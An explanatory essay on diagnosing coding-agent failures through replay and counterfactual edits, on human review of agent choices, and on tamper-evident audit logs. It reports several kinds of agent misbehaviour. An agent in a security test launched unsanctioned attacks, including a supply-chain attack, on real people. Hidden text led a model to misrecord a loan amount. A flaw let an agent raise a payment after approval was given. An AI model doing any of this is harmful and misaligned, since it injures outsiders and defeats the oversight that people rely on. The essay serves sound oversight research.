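A judge's label is an opinion about a text. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked such opinions by restarting a coding agent partway through its own failed runs. For each point, they estimated the chance that the agent would still succeed:

```
V(t)    = probability of success when the agent continues after step t
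drop(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)
```

If 6 of 8 restarts from just before a step succeed and 1 of 8 from just after it does, the estimated success rate drops by 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625, and that step was the main cause of the failure.

They did this for 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 restarts per run. Then they asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of the 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. GPT-6 Astra also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator flagged one of those ten runs, but five of the ten human labels the researchers tested also fell on steps with no drop.

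Restarting the agent at the point suggested by the measurements raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting at the point a judge labeled slightly lowered it. In many runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, so no single decision caused the failure.

This method can't find a choice that the agent always makes. If the shop's agent leaves out delivery every time, every restart fails, so no step shows a drop. Shen and colleagues treat such tasks as doomed from the start. In their trial, 28 of the 150 tasks failed on all eight attempts. Many unwanted discretionary choices are probably like this because they come from habit. To expose the habit, somebody has to change the instructions or the agent.

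### How Causal Agent Replay tests a step

*Causal Agent Replay* describes a program that can make either change. It restores a recorded run at a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue. The five changes it offers correspond fairly well to the possible sources of a decision:

| Change | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Have the agent decide the step again | Whether the choice was a matter of luck |
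| Force a different action | Whether another choice would have avoided the failure |
| Replace a tool's result | Data or third-party text |
| Edit the earlier messages | Instructions, or something the agent wrote earlier |
| Switch to another model from that step on | The agent's own habits |

To find the step that caused a failure, the program uses the first change at every step:

1. It restores what the agent had in front of it at that step, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages.
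2. It keeps the earlier actions fixed, has the agent decide this step again, and runs the task to the end.
3. It repeats this many times. A scoring rule written by the developer marks each result as good or bad.
4. It calculates how much the share of bad results differs from the original outcome, with a confidence interval.
5. After testing every step, it picks the latest one at which deciding again still makes a clear difference.

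The method picks the latest step where redoing it could prevent the failure, because redoing an early step also redoes everything after it. Suppose the agent wrongly settles on $80 at step 3 and pays at step 4. Redoing the harmless search at step 1 also redoes step 3, which might go right this time, so the search appears to matter. Redoing step 4 changes nothing because the agent has already written down the amount, so the method picks step 3.

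This rule doesn't work well when two mistakes cause a failure together. Suppose the agent refunds a customer twice because it overlooks a message confirming the first payment (mistake A) and then skips a check before paying again (mistake B). If the agent makes each mistake 30% of the time when it decides afresh, it pays twice in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of runs. With one mistake held in place the figure is 30%, and with both it is 100%. *Causal Agent Replay* divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average what each mistake adds over every order of adding them:

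```
share of A = ½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1.00 − 0.30)
           = 0.105 + 0.350
           = 0.455
```

B gets the same share. The two shares add up to 0.91, the whole rise from 9% to 100%. In an artificial test with the same expected total, the program estimated the shares as 0.44 and 0.45.

The program's only other check against known answers was a three-step test, in which it found the step planted as the cause. The two tests show that the calculations work, but not how often the program would be right about a real agent with dozens of steps.

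For Ms Ortiz's refund, the most useful change is to the instructions. The shop could add "refunds include delivery" and replay the run from the start. If the agent then proposes $86, filling the gap in the instructions was enough to prevent the failure, and the shop has also tested its fix.

### The case for running the changed history

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should normally be required to test a suspected cause by correcting it and running the agent again. They argue that a label based on a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. Many methods define a cause as something whose correction would have changed the outcome, but then have a model predict the correction's effect. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example,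 a language model judges how a corrected step would have affected later steps, without running them.

Counting failures by label can also mislead if you don't know how common each label is overall. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety benchmark in which 84.9% of the unsafe actions followed attacks hidden in replies from outside services. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify put the attack there, so the first figure doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous. Similarly, a shop that traces 80% of its failures to agents' own choices has learned little if agents also made 80% of all the choices.

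To test an explanation, they would restore the agent's situation partway through the run, alter only the part of the history that the explanation names, and let the agent continue. They describe four kinds of alteration:

- Repair an error in the history.
- Keep the words the same but attribute them to a different source.
- Replace the history with harmless text of the same length.
- Insert an error where there was none.

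An agent may treat a choice differently depending on whether the software attributes it to the agent or to somebody else. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented identical wrong claims either as a model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The attributed source changed how often models openly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Under the proposed standard, anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused a failure should show what happens when the agent continues from the same state without it, or use a method that takes less compute and whose accuracy has been checked against such runs. They should also report a "replay certificate", which measures how closely restored runs match the original when nothing has been changed.

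An experiment shows why the certificate is needed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each state five times, using a fixed program in place of the model. The five copies always agreed with one another, and their fingerprints matched the saved state. Yet they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools' failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in every case because the program retried failed calls, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. Whether such small differences would change a model's decisions is still unknown.

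Meeting the standard for every failure would take a lot of work. Some alterations also create impossible situations. For example, if an agent deleted a file and someone edits the history to say that it didn't, the file is still missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge this, and the remedy is to restart before the deletion. For a $6 shortfall, a judge's guess and one targeted replay are probably enough. The full standard makes more sense for a failure that recurs or one that people will argue about.

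### Random results and actions that cannot be repeated

A single replay proves little, because the agent may choose differently the second time. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, none of four answers matched the earlier one. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 answers. Most companies use hosted models, so they have to compare failure rates over many runs.

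Suppose the agent leaves out delivery in 3 of 10 replays under the old instructions and in none of 10 under the new ones. Even if the new rule did nothing, all three failures would fall under the old instructions about 10% of the time, so the shop would need more replays before trusting the rule. If the figures were 7 of 10 and none of 10, that chance would be below 0.2%, and ten replays of each would be enough.

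Actions with lasting effects are harder to replay. Repeating Ms Ortiz's refund with the shop's real tools would pay her again, and *Causal Agent Replay* doesn't cover such tools. Software can return the saved results of the original calls instead, but only while the agent keeps making the same calls. If the agent tries to refund $86 this time, there is no saved result for that call. A simulated payment service could generate one. If the shop only wants to know which amount the agent would choose, it can stop the replay when the agent proposes the call.

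The shop also needs the saved results from the earlier steps, because its database now shows that Ms Ortiz has had a refund. An agent that read today's entry might reasonably conclude that she was owed $6 or nothing.

Shen and colleagues ran their agents in containers with no network access, but could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs exactly. The other 24 printed values that changed each time. Runs by an agent that searches the live web would presumably be harder to reproduce.

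### Mistakes left over from earlier tasks

Sometimes the run that fails contains no bad decision, because the mistake was already there when it began. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* with 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, working on the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but nobody told the agent the results.

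Ten agents completed 51% of the chains on average, although they completed about 95% of requests when each request started from correct code. Part of this gap is expected, because twenty independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The 51% includes chains in which an agent made a mistake and later repaired it.

A better comparison is how agents handled the next request on different versions of the code. On their own code that had passed the tests, they did almost as well as on the developers' code, with an average difference of one percentage point. After a single unnoticed mistake, the next request failed nearly three times as often. Some of those requests were harder to begin with, but agents still failed them 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same requests on the developers' code. They eventually repaired only 14% to 33%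 of the failed tests.

An agent can also mistake an earlier agent's choice for the user's when that choice breaks no test. Suppose Nikos's agent chooses single-blind review on Monday, and on Friday another agent adds emails that tell reviewers who wrote each paper. Friday's agent is following the existing site, which looks like good evidence of what Nikos wants, and its log contains nothing about Monday's choice. A log entry that cites existing code as its source should therefore link to the record of the change that introduced that code.

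If the project keeps a copy of the code after each request, a programmer can quickly find the request that introduced a fault. The programmer tests the middle copy, then the middle of the half in which the fault first appeared, and so on. Searching twenty copies takes at most five tests, provided the fault stayed in the code once it appeared.

Asking another agent to look for the mistake is less reliable. The models in the study judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time. Telling a model only that verification had failed, then giving it one chance to repair the code, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. In a further test with two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the message that verification had failed. Likewise, an employee who reports "you left out the $6 for delivery" should get a better repair than one who reports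 only that the refund was wrong.

### Why an agent attacked outsiders during a test

Replay can also help explain much more serious conduct than a short refund. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of agents' hacking abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. The model was Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

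Nobody had asked for these actions, so the agent chose them itself, but that doesn't explain why. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that researchers did not yet know when the agent had realized its actions were real. If it had thought the whole scenario was fictional, clearer instructions might have prevented the attack. Anthropic had found such a problem in separate incidents involving Claude. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

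AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Replaying the scenario could help test whether a mistaken belief was to blame. An investigator could rebuild it in a closed simulation and compare how often the model attacked when it was and wasn't told that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Fewer attacks when it was told would suggest that the belief was part of the cause. If the rate stayed the same, the fix would more likely be to change the model's training and limit what it can access. Neither result would be conclusive, since the model might not believe what it was told.

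Simulations can also show whether only one model behaves this way. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

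## Reviewing the agent's choices without reading everything

A supervisor seldom has time to replay a failed run while the agent is still working. Nikos might have half an hour to look over a day's changes before his site goes live, and the shop's employee perhaps half a minute for each email. A record of the agent's choices can help them only if they look at it and can easily find the important choices.

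### How often developers look at the record

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, half of them daily, in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions, whereas 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions and 53% restricted what an agent could access. Claude Code, which 79% of them used, saves a transcript of each session by default, so many of the developers who didn't report logging or auditing probably had a record they never opened.

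More of these developers had stepped in because of unwanted choices than because of dangerous commands. About 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Permission prompts mostly cover commands and files, so they don't cover what developers most often correct.

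Developers who are careful with code aren't necessarily careful with approvals. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure for everyone else was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They only hypothesize that a preview of an action's effects would lead to better decisions.

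The survey relied on self-reports, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative, so the 20% is only a rough guide. Some developers want better records. When the researchers asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 35% of the 175 usable answers included a request for agents that show what they are doing and why. One developer wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log".

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, help explain why people neglect the logs they have. They interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its results, but they rarely watched its log or reasoning while it worked. The researchers think this was partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.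 When they reviewed the results, they used four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair. But the shortcuts are a poor way to find choices the agent made itself. Ms Ortiz's voucher may never have been in the plan, and Nikos's site would pass its tests with either kind of blinding. The last shortcut is the most worrying, because a developer who doesn't know a subject is the least likely to notice that the agent had an alternative.

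### How approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. A high approval rate is expected because most commands are routine, but the difference still suggests that people think more about a plan than about a single command. A short list of the agent's choices is more like a plan, so there is some reason to hope that people would read it.

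Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic check, which can replace the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

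Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so real developers may be more careful. Having little to lose doesn't explain why the testers did worse later on, since they had as little to lose at the start. However, those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click.

Replacing people with the automatic check wouldn't help Nikos. The check screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and an edit that leaves authors' names visible is none of these.

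*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and finds that asking them about more actions can make an agent less safe, because routine requests use up the attention they need to catch dangerous ones. The result comes from a model rather than from observed behavior, but Anthropic's figures fit it. Reviewers were less than a third as likely to refuse a dangerous command that arrived after 50 prompts as one that arrived early.

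Users who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But interruptions rose with experience too, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch and step in when something goes wrong, which works only for mistakes they can see happening.

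In the same study, Claude Code's most common reason for stopping by itself was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). The user's answers count as later confirmation, so software should save them with the options Claude Code offered.

### What people understand of code they did not write

A reviewer who doesn't understand the code can hardly tell which choices it contains. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own programs and added new features, this time all using the chatbot.

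The agent's users did better on the first task but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They were not much better at adding features, even though they started from better programs, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that advantage. Most of them still preferred the agent.

The agent had shown these students each edit and summarised what it had done, but the gap remained. A list of choices may not solve the problem either, because it is one more thing to read. Students who accepted the changes to each file separately averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits by typing their next prompt. But these groups had only seven and six students, and the first group had also done better on a quiz beforehand.

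Balepur and colleagues asked what the code contained and how it behaved, but not which decisions the agent had made. In the Aporia study, programmers who answered design questions described their code's policies more accurately. This suggests that asking people to decide may work better than telling them what an agent decided.

### Choosing which choices to show

The order of the list matters a great deal if people read only a little of it. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) proposes five criteria for choosing which of an agent's decisions to scrutinize: the decision's possible consequences, how much of the system it affects, how uncertain its basis is, how hard it is to undo, and how much effort it takes to check. The paper leaves open how to combine these criteria.

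A reviewer can start with the choices that have no source in the user's words, the standing instructions or the data. A program can look for a source without relying on the agent's confidence, which is often too high. Most of the choices without a source will be trivial, such as variable names, so the program then has to rank them.

The obvious ranking puts the choices most likely to be wrong at the top. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that this wastes a limited budget, because it ignores how serious an error is, how much a reviewer could do about it and how long the review takes. A simple score that includes all of these is:

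```
value of review = chance of objection × loss prevented ÷ minutes needed
```

The table applies it to Nikos's site, with invented numbers. The loss is the hours of work needed to put things right.

| Agent's choice | Chance Nikos objects | Loss prevented | Minutes needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List reviewers alphabetically | 50% | 0.2 hours | 1 | 0.1 |
| Let reviewers see authors' names | 40% | 40 hours | 1 | 16 |
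| Email authors as soon as an editor enters a decision | 20% | 20 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Copy the colours of existing pages | 5% | 0.5 hours | 1 | 0.025 |

If Nikos had one minute to review a list of the agent's choices ranked by how likely he was to object, he would spend it on alphabetical order, even though the authors' names deserve 160 times as much of his attention.

Reversibility also affects when someone has to review a choice. *CASEL* (2026), which describes a controller for agents' tool calls, multiplies the chance of an error by its consequences but handles reversibility separately. It classes each action as read-only, reversible, compensable or irreversible, and the class limits how the agent may proceed. Leaving out Ms Ortiz's delivery charge is compensable, since the shop can send her another $6. Nikos can reorder a list next week. But reviewers can't forget authors' names once they've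 seen them, so he has to check the choice about names before the first reviewer logs in.

A review queue limited to irreversible actions might be short. In early 2026, Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But about half of those calls were for software engineering. For a shop's agent that sends emails all day, a much larger share of the calls would be irreversible.

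*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes limiting human review to changes that are contested, cross a boundary of authority or carry serious risk. It also warns that people who see only rare and difficult cases lose the routine practice they need to handle them. Adding a few low-ranked choices at random to each list would give reviewers some of that practice. It would also test the ranking. If Nikos objects to one in ten of these supposedly minor choices, the software is leaving too much off his list.

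### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to ask

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that adjusts how often it consults the developer using it. They first surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get past review, and twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

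Hedwig first applies fixed rules, such as a ban on changing the live site's settings. It then scores each remaining action, using features such as the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect and how the developer responded to similar actions before. In the researchers' demonstration, the score had three possible results:

- Above 0.90, the action goes ahead and appears only in a summary at the end of the session.
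- Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead with a short note for the developer to inspect afterwards.
- Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks.

Every approval or refusal adjusts the scoring, so a developer who keeps refusing changes to one part of the project will get more questions about that part.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, and no real ones. They gave Hedwig 20 past decisions for each and had it carry out two small tasks with 11 changes in total. A separate model judged that the cautious developer would want to see four of the changes. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. Claude Code, with the cautious developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about two of the four and missed the other two, which the file had told it to raise. For the permissive developer, the separate model judged that no questions were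 needed. Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none. With one run of each, the test illustrates the design but is weak evidence of how well it would work.

Learning from approvals is risky when people approve nearly everything. Hedwig may learn to stop asking after a tired developer clicks "yes" fifty times. It also tracks how carefully the developer reviews changes, which could reduce this problem. But it doesn't yet consider whether an action can be undone, so a series of easy approvals might also loosen its control over irreversible actions, unless a fixed rule prevents this.

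When a system like Hedwig lets a change through because the developer approved similar ones earlier, the developer hasn't seen this change, so the record should name the learned policy as the approver.

### A review budget for 40 choices

Even a perfect ranking can only rank what is on the list. Suppose an agent makes 40 choices that deserve an entry, and a program lists them with a precision and recall of 0.66, roughly AssumptionMiner's score under its stricter rule:

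```
real choices listed = 0.66 × 40   ≈ 26
entries on the list = 26.4 ÷ 0.66 = 40
false entries       = 40 − 26.4   ≈ 14
choices not listed  = 40 − 26.4   ≈ 14
```

The list has 40 entries and the agent made 40 choices, so its length would look right even to someone who knew how many choices the agent had made.

At two minutes an entry, Nikos would need 80 minutes to read the whole list and would spend about 27 of them on false entries. In half an hour he can read 15 entries. If the list is in random order, about ten of those will be real, which is a quarter of the agent's 40 choices. With a good ranking, those ten would be the most important on the list, but he still wouldn't see any of the 14 choices that the program missed. Suppose five of the 40 choices are serious and the program is equally likely to miss any choice, independently of the others. The chance that all five are on the list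 is 0.66⁵, or about one in eight.

False entries can also do harm. If an entry lists logins as expiring after an hour when they never expire, Nikos may approve it and believe his site has a protection it lacks. Each entry should therefore link to the code or action behind it.

Nikos can reasonably sign off on the entries he has read, but not on the agent's choices as a whole. The sign-off should record which entries he opened and what he decided about each. Every other choice, listed or not, remains the agent's, without his approval. A single button marked "I have reviewed the agent's decisions" would record that he had reviewed 40 decisions when he had considered ten.

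A second list can help estimate how many choices are missing. Suppose another model makes its own list. After someone removes the false entries, each list has 26 real choices, and 17 of them appear on both, so together the lists contain 35 different choices. If the two models miss things independently, the total is about 26 × 26 ÷ 17, or 40, so around five choices are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The two models will probably overlook many of the same choices, which makes the estimate too low, so Nikos should treat five as a minimum.

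### Whether people should still read the code

Some researchers doubt that people should inspect most agent-written code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can serve every purpose of human code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge within a team, at lower cost. Developers in large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. If agents write the code and people must still approve it, the review queue grows with the agents' output and approval becomes a formality. The results on permission prompts support that last point, although reading code and answering prompts are different tasks.

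Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code that a named person has to answer for. The paper synthesises existing research and includes no new experiment. Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing agent may silently approve code it should have questioned, may share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code, and may obey instructions hidden in the code.

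This proposal has difficulty with discretionary choices. A reviewing agent can compare the code with Nikos's request, but single-blind and double-blind review both satisfy the request, so it has no error to report. Someone who knows what the conference wants has to choose between them. Monperrus expects developers to spend more time specifying what they want, and would settle architectural questions in design documents and decision records. That makes a record of the agent's choices more important, because nobody would come across them by reading the code.

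*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform that handles notes, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. She could not realistically read all the code. One agent wrote it, and another reviewed it without seeing the first agent's conversation. She approved the approach before work began, tried out the changes on a private copy and decided what went live. The agents had no access to the live data.

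She could judge a page by using it, but for backups and audits she depended on automated checks, and several of these failed silently. Some monitors confirmed that steps in a backup had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and reported no failure. One report based its pass rate only on checks that had returned a result. If 5 of 50 checks never ran and the other 45 passed, the report would show 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified long-running jobs as failures and repeatedly tried to repair them, which disrupted the platform.

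She began to test the checks by recreating faults to see whether the checks would catch them. Ferris and Bonilla found that her collection of checks covered 69 of 84 items in published security guidance. The case involved one person and one platform, with no comparison, so it can't show whether her method led to fewer defects.

She kept control of a working system without reading its code, which partly supports Monperrus. The case also shows why an agent's "pass" isn't enough by itself. A list of the agent's choices can fail in the same way, because an empty list may mean that the agent chose nothing or that the program making the list crashed. The record should state that the program ran and which files it covered. The shop could also plant a known choice in a test run, such as a voucher that nobody requested, and check that it appears on the list.

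### Putting one agent in charge of the whole

When several agents write and review the work, they can leave a problem unattended if it lies outside every agent's own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance.

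With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agents' programs. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap was only 3 points, while four other Claude models had gaps of 12 to 17. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing cases, or try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

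Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, with fewer neglected problems, though not with every model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

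In the teams without a lead, probably no single coder decided to miss more cases of sepsis. The balance between missed cases and cost came from eight parts that different agents had built, so a record organised by agent could attribute every part correctly and still have no entry for the most important choice. A safety lead could be responsible for writing that entry. A human supervisor could also read the safety specification, which is short, before the coding starts. But an agent wrote the specification, so a person still has to confirm the balance it sets.

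## Using the record to assign responsibility

Whoever confirms such a balance may have to answer for it later. People will then use the record to decide who must explain or pay for an outcome, and some of them would benefit if the record were different. Suppose the shop refuses Ms Ortiz's voucher. The employee says the agent thought of the voucher, the manager says the employee approved it, and the company that supplied the agent says the shop could have switched vouchers off. They need a record that none of them could have changed after the dispute began.

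### What makes a record usable as evidence

The agent's software should record a decision before acting on it. If it makes a payment first and logs it afterwards, a crash in between leaves the payment with no entry. A later entry also can't prove that anybody checked the payment beforehand. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) adds that the log is least reliable after an attack, when people most need it, because the attacker may have taken over the process that writes it.

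The agent must also be unable to alter the record. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft on the IETF's website, the platform that runs the log signs each entry, so an agent can't forge its own history. Signing doesn't stop the platform's owner, though, and Emirdag (2026) warns in *SCITT AI Agent Execution* that a company can change any log it controls. Outsiders therefore need a way to check the record without trusting the company.

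### A hash chain with three entries

A hash, the short fingerprint that can identify a version of an instruction file, can also protect a log. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, gives the rule as:

```
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))
```

JCS puts the previous record in a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes. SHA-256 turns those bytes into a fingerprint, and "hex" means the fingerprint is written as 64 letters and digits. The table uses invented four-character fingerprints. The last column isn't stored in the entry, since anyone can calculate it from the rest.

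| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee's request to refund Ms Ortiz and write to her | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | Refund of $80 | 3f9a | c41e |
| 3 | Email with a 10% voucher, proposed by the agent | c41e | 77b2 |

Suppose a manager later edits entry 1 so that the employee seems to have asked for a voucher. The fingerprint of entry 1 changes to 90d5, but entry 2 still contains 3f9a, and a checking program will detect the mismatch. The manager can update entry 2, but that changes its fingerprint, so entry 3 needs updating too. The forged chain is then consistent but ends in a different fingerprint, say 1ac8. Anyone who kept a copy of the original final fingerprint, 77b2, can tell that somebody changed the log. If nobody outside the shop kept a copy, the forged log will pass the check.

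Digital signatures make this harder because the manager would also need the signing key, but the shop may well hold that key. A chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software had wrongly recorded the voucher as the employee's idea, the chain would preserve the mistake.

### How Janus puts the record first

Janus, the program that Arslan built, makes an agent's payment wait for its own paperwork:

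1. The agent proposes a payment, and Janus stores the proposal in a signed hash chain.
2. A "gate" applies the company's rules to the stored facts. If it needs an answer from a person or another program, Janus stores that answer too.
3. Janus stores the verdict, with its grounds and the version of the rules.
4. If the verdict allows it, the payment goes ahead.

An auditor with a copy of the log and one public key can recompute every verdict without running the model. How strictly Janus enforces a verdict depends on how it is connected to the agent. When the agent reaches its payment tool through Janus's MCP proxy, the proxy holds the call until the record is safely stored. When a developer builds Janus into the agent's own code, that code makes the payment and can do so even if Janus refuses it.

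To test the log, Arslan killed the program at every step of a set of scenarios. In all 225 runs, the program resumed and reached the right outcome. In a separate 72-hour test, the log stayed intact through 81,033 forced crashes. A laptop checked a log of 100 million events in just over four minutes. But when Arslan killed the main copy of the log while it was running and a backup took over, one in 40 of the entries Janus had already confirmed was missing. The remaining log still passed verification, so a clean check doesn't prove that a log is complete.

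To test Janus with a real model, Arslan wrote 50 loan applications for an imaginary bank with a €5,000 limit. When the limit was in the model's prompt, the model declined every application over it, and Janus made no difference. When the limit was only in Janus's rules, and the prompt still stated the currency unit, the model approved six loans over the limit. The agent paid all six without Janus and none with it. A three-line check on the amount would have stopped the same payments, as Arslan points out, but Janus also provided evidence of why each one was stopped.

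That evidence could help assign responsibility for the six approvals. For each one, the log holds the reasons the model gave and fingerprints of the input it received. If the bank had kept its prompts, an investigator could confirm that nobody had told the model about the limit. The approvals would then be choices left to the model rather than disobedience, and the bank would need to change its prompt.

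Janus relies on the agent to state the amount correctly. In one application, hidden text led the model to record a request for €40,000 as €4,000. Arslan later replaced the model that reviewed applications with a program that approved everything, and Janus let the €4,000 payment through because it was under the limit.

While designing this experiment, Arslan found a more serious fault in Janus, which tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step but not to the amount. An agent could ask for approval of 100, change the figure to 1,000,000 while the request was pending, and have the approval count for the larger sum. Each log entry was valid by itself, so the audit found nothing wrong. The first repair could still be bypassed in five ways, which Arslan also closed. An approval is therefore poor evidence unless the record ties it to exactly what the person saw. Even in the repaired version,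 a security device used to confirm an approval doesn't show the amount.

Only Arslan has used Janus. Whoever holds its signing key can still write a false but consistent history. Arslan has designed but not built a way to deposit fingerprints with outsiders, which would help expose such a history.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

An outside auditor's job would be easier if every company's logs had the same format. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail proposes one, but it is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, shows no route to publication as a standard, and the August revision expires in February 2027.

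The revision requires software to log a decision to refuse an action, or to refer it to a person, before the action could have happened. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, every payment or message needs one entry for the permission and another for the result. Sharif also wants a separate program to write the log wherever the agent has a verified identity, because an agent that keeps its own log could leave things out.

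The format has an entry type called "decision" for decisions the agent makes autonomously. An entry can include the agent's confidence, the rule that governed the decision, and the number of alternatives considered. The voucher's entry might show that the agent considered one alternative, but not what it was. The entry type also doesn't reliably show that the agent had a choice, because the refund to Ms Ortiz's card could appear as a "decision" even though a standing instruction required it. The format has fields for a person who overrides the agent, but none for a user who specified the choice beforehand.

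Another draft on the IETF's website argues that auditors of agents need to link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. A record that linked these four would come closer to showing who made each decision.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Sharif offers the format as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but the draft wrongly attributes to Article 12 a duty to follow recognised standards and gives an outdated starting date of August 2026.

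The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These must include events relevant to spotting risks or major changes in the system and to monitoring it after sale and in operation. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must also monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

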